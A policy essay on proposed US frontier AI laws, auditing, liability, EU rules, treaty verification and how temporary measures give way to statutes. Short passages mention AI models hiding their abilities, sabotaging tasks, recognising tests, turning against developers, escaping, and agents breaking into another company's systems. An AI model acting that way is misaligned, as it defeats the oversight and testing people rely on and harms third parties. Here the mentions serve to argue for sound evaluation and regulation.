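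The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this industry of private assessors would have to start from nothing. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could perhaps test faster and more independently. But a requirement to test before release would have force only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

The shortage of tests is a good reason to pay many people to invent them, but a weaker reason to let developers hire the people who apply them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, shows why. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80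 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Judging whether an AI model is hiding its abilities is much harder than measuring smoke, so an auditor who wanted to please a developer would find it easier to do so. The case for assigning auditors is therefore probably stronger in AI than it was in Gujarat.

### The three federal proposals

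Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals by the first week of December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act.

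Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The main differences in their comparison follow.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Who tests models | Licensed private auditors | Licensed private auditors | Government evaluators inside the companies |
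| Main condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | Yes, if CAISI requires them |

Gladstone's plan went further than any of the three. Its proposed agency would license both the training and release of powerful models, and training above a higher compute limit would be a crime. MONITOR comes closest because it requires approval, but only at release, when the weights already exist and the developer may have used the model internally for months. SAFE would close part of this gap by also testing models before internal use.

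A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had set out three minimum demands in a September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026): binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act does not meet the first demand. SAFE comes closest to meeting all three, since government evaluators are independent of the companies, though not of the government.

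### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how much depends on a bill's definitions. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers by revenue and AI development spending over three years, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. A *large* developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it complies. A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire an *independent verification organization*. This is a licensed private auditor that can see the developer's unredacted records at any time and continually assesses whether its precautions are good enough.

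A start-up with a dangerous model but little revenue would therefore escape the continuous assessment. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending on security and evaluation as development spending, so these precautions could help move a company into a higher tier, though the effect is probably small at these sums.

A more serious weakness is that the regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.1 × 10^25. That is far below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover the new model.

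The auditors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test allows more danger as a model becomes more valuable. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass with any risk below 5 percent, because 5 percent of $1 trillion is $50 billion. A company with a less useful model would have to meet a stricter limit. Risk limits that don't depend on a model's benefits, such as those the government could set under SAFE, avoid this problem but require officials to decide how much risk is tolerable.

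The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes little about the regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, notes that the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security appears in a single line of the definitions. That official's duties would include licensing the auditors, writing their conflict-of-interest rules and setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Most of the main rules would be due within 180 days, when the office might still be hiring its first staff.

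Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, praises the sponsors for turning part of the Great American AI Act into a bill in seven weeks, but notes that the July bill had no protection for whistleblowers. This is a serious omission because auditors will miss some problems that employees know about.

### Standards and limits on growth under SAFE

Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would also have to report incidents and would face civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the text.

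SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with automated AI research. It would let CAISI require a company to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources it puts into development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

A limit on resources is easier to enforce than a limit on capability growth, because inspectors can count the chips a company uses for research. But it wouldn't prevent a sudden jump in capability from better methods that make the same chips more productive. A limit on capability growth addresses the danger more directly, but a company could meet it by choosing tests on which its models improve slowly. CAISI would probably need both limits, along with the power to choose the tests.

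The 18-month delay applies to most of the bill, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Congress could shorten the delay for the simplest duties. Companies already publish safety frameworks and report incidents under state law, so federal versions of those requirements could take effect within weeks. Government testing would have to wait until the evaluators are in place.

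All the proposals must be reintroduced in January 2027, because unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends. Democrats will control the new Congress, but they will need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE's one Republican sponsor "a start". Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act.

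### State law as a minimum or a maximum

The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Developers prefer a single set of rules, and a small developer could struggle to follow 50 different sets. But Representative Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, had already called this kind of federal override a "non-starter", as the Washington Examiner reported. By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws.

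This change makes a weak federal law less harmful, because states can still adopt binding standards if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act without them. Maloy defends the same arrangement in SAFE because it leaves Utah and other states room for their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. But a developer may have to satisfy several regulators who disagree about what is safe. A federal agency could reduce this burden by sharing its test results with the states, so that each developer goes through one set of tests even if the states draw different conclusions.

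### Making developers pay for harm

A regulator can only forbid the dangers it thinks of, but *liability*, the duty to compensate people for harm, gives developers a reason to look for others. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face again, Hugging Face could presumably sue without showing which OpenAI employees had been careless.

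Liability deters companies less effectively as the potential harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it has at most half the legal incentive it should have to prevent the damage. It has no legal incentive to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

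*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests making developers pay extra for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. A company whose model caused $10 million of damage, with a 1 percent risk of a $100 billion disaster, would owe up to $1 billion more. This gives the company an incentive to reduce the risk before a catastrophe, while it can still pay. However, a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and the earlier figures for epidemics show how widely such estimates can differ.

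The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar complaint about a federal blueprint it reviewed. The blueprint supports liability for severe harms in a single principle but doesn't define the legal standard. Congress would have to decide, for example, whether passing an audit protects a company in court. Full protection would give companies little reason to do more than pass the audit, while no protection would give them less reason to welcome auditors. A court could reasonably treat a good audit as evidence of care, but not as proof.

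### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding rules on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

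The Act does not require a licence. Companies do their own testing, but the European Commission can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

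The highest European fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The July FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking most of its rules, so one violation lasting a year could bring a fine of up to $365 million. The European maximum is higher than that for any company with more than about $12 billion in annual turnover.

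The EU's approach also adapts better to changing technology, because the Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold and can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the Act's general requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused but must still obey the Act.

The rules apply mainly when a company puts a model on the European market, so it is less clear how they apply to a model that an American company uses only for its own research. SAFE would do more about such models. An American legislator could combine Europe's flexible threshold and fines with testing before internal use.

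### Research that gives a regulator something to require

A regulator cannot usefully require a model to be "safe" until someone has worked out how to check. For some dangers the method is fairly clear. AISI can test whether a model can break into a network by building a test network and letting it try. Nobody has an equally direct test for whether a model would turn against its developer if it became powerful enough.

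Part of the difficulty is that ruling out rare failures takes many tests. Suppose a standard says that a model may sabotage no more than one task in 1,000. To be 95 percent confident that the model meets it, testers have to see about 3,000 tasks in a row without sabotage. If the limit is one in a million, they need about three million. Even then, the result is reliable only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use, and models increasingly recognise tests. Longer tests do not solve that problem, so researchers need methods that look inside a model for signs of its intentions, or ways of limiting the damage it can do whatever its intentions are.

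Public funding for this research has been small compared with what companies spend. In 2023 the National Science Foundation and private donors offered up to $20 million for research on safe AI systems. That is 0.2 percent of the $10 billion a single company would have to spend on development to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

The money also has to arrive early. A research project can easily take three years, and a standard based on it then needs time for other laboratories to repeat the work and for companies to object. If Congress funds the research only after it creates a regulator, the regulator will have to begin with rules about documents, which it can check immediately. Grants should also come with secure access to versions of the models that the public cannot use.

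### What a treaty would have to verify

A lasting framework eventually needs some agreement between countries as well, but a promise is not enough when each side could gain a great deal by breaking it in secret. Suppose a country gains *G* if it cheats without being caught and loses *L* if it is caught in time. Cheating does not pay if the probability of detection, *D*, satisfies:

*D* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

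If the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, inspectors must catch more than half of all attempts to deter cheating. If the gain is four times the loss, they must catch more than 80 percent. A country that expects superhuman AI to bring a decisive military advantage will value the gain very highly, so an AI treaty may need better verification than most arms control agreements have.

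Inspectors would have to verify that known data centres are doing only what their owners declare, and look for secret ones. Nuclear inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s, but learned the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. AI inspectors would also have to work without learning the weights of a company's models or the contents of its customers' data, because otherwise no country would let them in.

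*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one way of checking a known data centre. Each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a full record of its training runs, and inspectors would take chips at random and check that their snapshots came from a declared run. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips were doing forbidden work, inspecting 300 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The method fails if a country keeps the 1,000 chips somewhere inspectors don't know about, so inspectors also need to know how many chips exist and where the manufacturers sent them.

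Newer training methods have made it harder for inspectors to detect training. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successes. From the outside, much of this work looks like a model answering customers' questions, so an inspector who can only tell heavy chip use from light would miss it.

A test data centre would let engineers find such weaknesses before a treaty depends on the technology. One team would run permitted work on the chips, another would try to hide a forbidden training run, and the inspectors would try to catch it. The engineers should also measure false alarms. If a method wrongly reports a violation in 1 percent of inspections, 1,000 inspections a year would produce ten false accusations, and any of them could end the agreement. Chinese engineers would also need to be able to examine the equipment, because their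 government will not trust a device that only Americans have checked.

Doing this early has a good precedent. In 1976, an international group of scientists began working on ways to detect secret nuclear explosions, and it ran several worldwide trials before countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty has not come into force, but its sensor network has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced.

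### From talks to a ban

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted to give AI that control, so the agreement required no concessions or inspectors. A promise to warn each other about an escaped AI system would be a sensible next step, since such a system would endanger both countries and neither would have to give up any research.

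Limits on training would be much harder to negotiate. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States and could see a freeze as a way to make its disadvantage permanent. The United States would be reluctant to relax the chip controls that give it a lead. Verification cannot settle this disagreement over terms, because it only checks whether each side is keeping them.

Britain has proposed a broader and looser arrangement, the "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that Britain would seek it during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a useful place to agree on what counts as a serious incident. But it usually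 works by consensus, so its most reluctant member will probably limit how strong the text can be.

The most demanding option is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training GPT-4 probably took about 20 times the upper limit. Countries would also have to register and monitor any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

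The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limit of 10^24 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them need about five years to reach that limit. With 1,000 chips, a secret project would need less than a month. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since each improvement would let a smaller group of chips do more.

MIRI believes these measures would be technically sufficient if countries adopted them today, but acknowledges that the political will does not exist. The measures would require very large sacrifices. Companies could keep offering existing models but would have to stop building more capable ones, and governments would have to police some kinds of scientific research. A person could reasonably accept this if they put the chance of extinction at 50 percent, but probably not if they put it at 0.1 percent.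 The verification work is easier to defend because MIRI's treaty and a more modest one would both need it.

### The case against a permanent regulator

Critics of a new agency worry first about *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. From 1938, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and in four decades it admitted no new major carrier. A board that licensed AI models could protect today's leading developers in the same way.

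AI companies are already trying to influence the law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that became public in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomes the companies' calls for regulation but wants the law to require independent monitors inside every developer, because Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves.

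Monitors inside a company can also be captured by it. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. SAFE's evaluators would work for the government, which reduces the risk, but they would work alongside the developer's staff every day and might hope to join them. Moving evaluators between companies and barring them from jobs there for a few years would reduce the risk further, though the job ban would also make evaluators harder to recruit. Leaving state laws in place would also protect the public, since a company would have to capture several regulators instead of one.

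The regulator could also serve the president's interests. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the auditors. Senate confirmation and a fixed term would make it harder to dismiss an official for an unwelcome finding about a favoured company.

Even an honest regulator will block some useful models and approve some dangerous ones, and it will get more blame for approving the dangerous ones. Over time this tends to make an agency too cautious, as Winter and Bullock think happened with nuclear power. But without an agency, the government can still make these decisions, and officials may do so without published standards or a hearing, as the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

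The hardest objection to answer is that the agency licensing the testers would be permanent. Freedman replies that independent verifiers can adapt as the technology changes, but this applies to the tests, not to the agency. Its staff, its budget and the companies that benefit from its rules will make it difficult to abolish. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board only after 46 years. An AI regulator that kept out new companies for even five years could decide which developers survive.

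## Moving from temporary measures to permanent ones

A president can cancel an executive order in a day, whereas closing the Civil Aeronautics Board took an act of Congress. A government that follows the two-stage strategy has to replace easily cancelled measures with laws that are hard to repeal, and it can lose the protection during the transition.

### Speed against durability

Officials can act quickly under existing powers. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 took Anthropic's two newest models out of use the same evening. New statutes can be slow to take effect even after Congress passes them. A 2022 law requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) until October 2025 to finish the rules. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA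 Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026), the agency sent its final version to the White House for review in October 2026, a year after the deadline.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what each kind of measure contributes. Suppose that an executive order takes effect after three months and then has a 25 percent chance of cancellation each year. A statute takes effect after two and a half years and has a 5 percent annual chance of repeal. If a measure starts after *s* years and its annual chance of ending is *q*, the average time it is in force during the first *T* years is:

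(1 − *e*^(−λ(*T* − *s*))) / λ, where λ = −ln(1 − *q*)

| | Average years in force, first 3 years | Average years in force, first 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Order alone | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Statute alone | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Order until the statute starts | 2.2 | 7.9 |

A government should want both the order, which does more in the first three years, and the statute, which does more over ten. But on these numbers, there is only a 52 percent chance that the order will still be in force when the statute starts. If it isn't, there will be no rule from the time the order ends until the statute starts.

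The calculation assumes that every rule is good, but a bad statute is just as hard to repeal as a good one. On these numbers, a bad statute would last nearly 20 years on average, compared with about three and a half for a bad order. Congress should therefore put what it understands well into the statute and leave the details it is less sure of to rules that officials can change.

Quick measures also often rely on powers that Congress granted for another purpose. The June letter used export law, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects officials to keep improvising case by case unless Congress passes new legislation. Such improvising makes it hard for companies to know the rules, and an official can easily single out a company for unrelated reasons.

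### Reversal: the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes it as the first real example of a training-compute threshold. The order directed the Commerce Department to make developers report their plans for training powerful models, the results of their safety tests, and any plans to acquire very large computing clusters. According to ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, the order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, which caused some controversy because that law mainly covers industrial supplies for national defence. The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, but the Biden administration left office without finalising it.

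President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 revoked actions. Trump also told officials to review all agency actions taken under the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate.

A final reporting rule would have been harder to repeal, because a department normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments first. But the Commerce Department took more than ten months to publish its first version of the rule, which left only four months before the change of president.

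The order's duty to report was unfinished and did not survive, but other parts of the work outlasted the order. The AI Safety Institute, which the department announced two days after Biden signed, had its own staff and still exists as CAISI. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was a definition that other legislators could copy, and it reappeared in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

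### Lapse: security rules for chemical plants

After the attacks of September 2001, members of Congress worried that terrorists would attack chemical plants or steal from them, but could not agree on what to require. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security*, they had introduced bills on the subject in four successive Congresses. In October 2006 they settled for a short provision in a spending law. The provision, reproduced in *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations*, gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue interim rules for high-risk plants. The rules would apply until a later law replaced them, but the legal authority for them would end after three years.

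Congress kept the programme going with short extensions until December 2014, when it passed a fuller law that also had an end date. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes* lists three more extensions after that, the last in July 2020, one day before the deadline. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing, the chance that five in a row will pass is 59 percent.

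The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. But as the Congressional Research Service reported in *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), an objection in the Senate kept the bill from coming up, and the programme's authority expired on 28 July 2023. Senator Rand Paul, who blocked the bill, argued that the rules burdened businesses and duplicated other programmes. The second point had some support, since the Government Accountability Office had found partly overlapping requirements in six of the eight federal programmes it reviewed. The overlap was a good reason to amend the rules, but because they had an end date, one senator could stop all of them without proposing a replacement.

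About 3,200 plants no longer had to follow their security plans, and inspections ended. The government also stopped continuously checking about 500,000 workers and visitors against its terrorist watchlist. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, CISA had spent about $500,000 a year on these checks, or roughly a dollar per person. Companies cannot run the checks themselves because they have no access to the watchlist.

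CISA's chemical security staff shrank later, from 214 people in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in fiscal year 2025. The lapse was not the only cause, because the agency was losing people throughout. But jobs are hard to defend in a programme that no longer has legal authority. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) reported that the administration had asked Congress to eliminate the programme's 224 positions and its $40 million in funding.

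Nobody can now easily tell how much the rules achieved. GAO asked for the old inspection data and found that CISA no longer kept it in a form ready to review. Almost three years after the lapse, CISA had not assessed how ending the programme had affected security.

### Obsolescence: Gladstone's compute tiers

Gladstone's action plan gave an example of how a regulator might sort models by training compute, with thresholds at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Developers in the middle tier would have had to protect their models' weights, and the top tier was for models too dangerous to develop for the time being. Analysts estimate that GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 operations to train. If that is right, the top tier would have included GPT-4, which was already on sale, although press accounts put the highest threshold just above it.

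Edouard Harris, the lead author of Gladstone's plan, told critics online that the numbers were not recommendations but illustrations of how to calculate a consistent set of thresholds. He expected any particular figure to go out of date quickly. The plan left regulators to set and update their own thresholds, but Congress could still have made the mistake of copying the figures into a statute.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer in December 2026 could match GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the original compute, or just under 10^24 operations. A model as capable as GPT-4 would then have dropped from the top tier to the lowest of the three, so the thresholds would be too loose for anyone who wanted to control a fixed ability. If the compute used to train leading models also kept growing fourfold a year, it would have risen nearly fiftyfold, and the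 ban at 10^25 would cover a great many ordinary products. That would be too strict for anyone who wanted to control only the frontier.

A legal limit on compute also gives developers a reason to find methods that use less of it, and those methods make compute a worse measure of danger. Thresholds are also harder to lower than to raise, because lowering one imposes a duty on companies that will object.

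### Crowding out: a three-year bar on state laws

A weak temporary rule can also keep a stronger one from being adopted. Critics expected this from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, says the draft would have overridden for three years state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but not those on how people use AI.

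Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, said the draft takes the current floor for state legislation and "turns it into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Bullock was less worried about the draft's effect on existing state laws than about its effect on those that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He expected states to adopt laws that were politically impossible in 2026 as the risks became harder to deny. He also feared that Congress would leave its 2026 framework in place indefinitely, although more capable models might need stricter rules.

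A temporary bar on state laws can become permanent despite its end date. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year bar on state taxes on internet access, which it renewed several times and made permanent in 2016. Companies that benefit from a bar on state laws will lobby to keep it, and legislators who renew it only have to continue an existing policy.

Timing was another problem, because the bar would have started when the bill became law, while the federal auditing system needed detailed rules first. If those had taken as long as the rules on reporting cyberattacks, the states would have given up three years of lawmaking on audits with no federal audits in place. Roll Call reported that CAISI's authorities under the draft would also have ended after three years. If Congress had then renewed the bar but not those authorities, the states would still have been barred from acting after CAISI had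 lost its power to regulate.

The draft had advantages over state law. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed. He noted that Elon Musk's xAI can satisfy California's law with a brief, general safety document. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard for such documents. Bullock therefore thought that replacing only the matching state laws was a reasonable trade.

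Congress never passed the draft, so the critics' prediction remains untested. The chemical-plant law shows a way to avoid the problem. In December 2007 Congress added a paragraph to it that let states adopt stricter security rules unless they actually conflicted with the federal ones. A temporary federal rule with a similar paragraph would set a minimum and still allow stricter state rules.

### The recombinant-DNA pause

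Two older temporary measures did lead to something longer lasting. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

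About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. NIH issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence showed most experiments were safer than people had feared. A revised version still applies.

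Several things made this possible. The pause covered a short list of experiments, and everyone knew which meeting would reconsider it. NIH paid for much of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines through grants without waiting for Congress. It could also revise the guidelines itself. Few laboratories had the skills to do the work, and very little commercial money was at stake yet.

AI differs on almost all of these points. Private companies pay for most frontier research and are competing for enormous revenues, so no public funder has NIH's influence over them. Even the NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills to close that gap in 1977 but passed none. Biologists were also studying a fairly stable set of techniques, so they could relax their precautions as the evidence grew more reassuring. AI developers keep producing more capable systems,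 so a reassuring result about this year's model is weak evidence about next year's.

### The SALT I interim agreement

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I interim agreement, which froze the number of long-range ballistic missile launchers for five years and committed both sides to continue negotiating. When it expired in October 1977 without a successor, both governments said they would keep to its limits while the talks went on. They signed SALT II in 1979. The US Senate never approved that treaty, but both sides largely observed it until 1986. In 1991 they signed START I, which required large cuts.

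The two governments could accept a freeze because their forces were roughly comparable and each could count the other's missile silos from satellites. They had also promised not to interfere with those satellites. On the same day, they signed a treaty of unlimited duration restricting missile defences, so neither had to fear that the other would use the five years to build a shield.

The agreement had a serious weakness, because it counted launchers but not warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing under the freeze. A treaty that limited training compute could fail in the same way if developers found ways to get more capability from each operation.

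AI would be harder to freeze in other ways too. A thief can copy a model's weights in hours, whereas a missile silo takes a long time to build and stays where it is. A freeze would also lock in the American lead in chips. Nuclear weapons changed slowly enough that the nineteen years between the interim agreement and START I were tolerable, but a temporary AI agreement would need a successor much sooner. The most useful precedent is from October 1977, when the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a gap simply by announcing that they would keep observing limits that no longer bound them.

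### Choosing the drafting tools

A *sunset clause* ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. It suits measures that would do a lot of harm if mistaken, such as a power to stop companies from training models. Legislators may also accept a strong power more readily if they know it will end. It does not suit an agency that collects information or tests models, because experienced staff will leave as the date approaches and companies may stall until it passes. The choice depends on whether, if Congress does nothing, it would be worse to lose a good measure or to keep a bad one. Chemical plants lost protection that almost the whole House wanted to keep because Congress did not act.

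A softer version lets an agency renew its own rules. Under a 2025 executive order on energy regulation, agencies attach end dates to certain rules but can extend them by up to five years at a time, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026). One senator cannot end such a rule by blocking a vote. But an agency may renew everything out of habit, or let a useful rule expire because its leaders dislike it. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons for renewing a rule or letting it expire would make either decision easier to challenge.

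*Mandatory reviews* suit measures that should continue but probably contain errors. The reviewer should be independent of the agency and have a right to its data. A review achieves little if the agency can ignore it, so the law should require the agency to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date. The agency could still refuse to act. When GAO recommended that CISA offer chemical companies a voluntary way to check their workers, CISA disagreed, and only Congress could have required it to comply.

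A *trigger* is a condition, agreed in advance, that brings a stronger measure into force or ends an existing one. Triggers are useful when legislators know how they would respond to a danger but not when it will arrive. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for AI companies. They would sort systems by expected harm and specify in advance the precautions for each level. Expected harm is closer than compute to what people care about, and it does not go out of date when training methods improve. But it is much harder to measure, and the epidemic forecasts differed by a factor of two hundred. In practice, a law could use compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide what happens next.

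A trigger can also end a measure. For example, if a government restricts access to a model because of its hacking skills, the restriction stops being useful once anyone can get an equally skilled open-weight model. It then inconveniences honest customers without stopping attackers. If the rule were written to expire at that point, officials would not have to admit publicly that the safeguard no longer works, which they are usually slow to do.

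*Definitions that an agency can update* suit anything likely to change faster than Congress legislates. Congress used one in the 2022 law on cyberattacks, which leaves CISA to define which companies have to report them. But nobody has to report until CISA finishes the definition, and companies spent much of the consultation asking for a narrower one. Congress can avoid this delay by writing a first definition into the statute, which the agency should then be able to broaden or narrow. The statute also has to grant this power explicitly, since courts, as Bullock notes, have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague wording.

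A new regulator also needs the staff and data of the body it replaces. AISI and its partner took five months to build the Zero Energy test network, and a successor that had to rebuild it would lose at least that much time. Staff are harder to transfer than equipment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the Great American AI Act would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, and many of them would leave if a transfer put them back on that scale.

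Legal terms can prevent a new regulator from using data the government already has. A company that shares test results under a voluntary agreement may have agreed to share them only with CAISI. If Congress then creates a separate regulator, the new agency might have to ask each company for permission to read the old files, and a company with embarrassing results could refuse. Officials can best prevent this when they write the voluntary agreement, by adding a sentence that lets CAISI pass the results to a future regulator, because companies that want good relations with the government have little reason to object then.

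### One clause, from agreement to statute

The voluntary framework of June 2026 gives the government early access to certain models. Written as a single sentence, such an agreement might read:

> The developer will give CAISI access to each new frontier model up to 30 days before public release.

A company could comply by granting access an hour before release, because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. The sentence does not define a frontier model or cover models that the company uses only internally. Either side can also walk away. Officials could correct the first fault immediately by changing "up to" to "at least". They could prepare for the handover by adding two more sentences:

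> CAISI may pass its test results to any agency that takes over its work and protects the results equally well. This agreement continues until a statutory duty replaces it, unless either side ends it with 90 days' notice.

The notice period does not stop a new president from ending the arrangement, but it gives Congress three months to react. A statute could then turn the promise into a duty:

A law could require developers to give CAISI access to each covered model, with and without its safeguards, at least 30 days before public release. They would also have to give at least five days' access before the model has unsupervised use of the internet or works on its own successor. The law would cover models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and CAISI could change this figure or add other models with similar abilities after publishing its reasons and allowing 30 days for comments.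 These duties would begin 60 days after enactment, whether or not CAISI had issued further rules. If a covered model broke into CAISI's reference network in more than half of its test runs, the developer would have to wait another 30 days before release. This delay would not apply once an open-weight model could do the same, though CAISI could replace the network with a harder one. The delay rule would end after four years unless Congress renewed it, while the other provisions would have no end date. GAO would review all of them every two years, and CAISI would have to answer its recommendations within 60 days. If Congress moved this work to another agency, CAISI's testing staff, equipment and records would move with it, and the staff would keep their pay. States could impose stricter duties unless a developer could not obey both.

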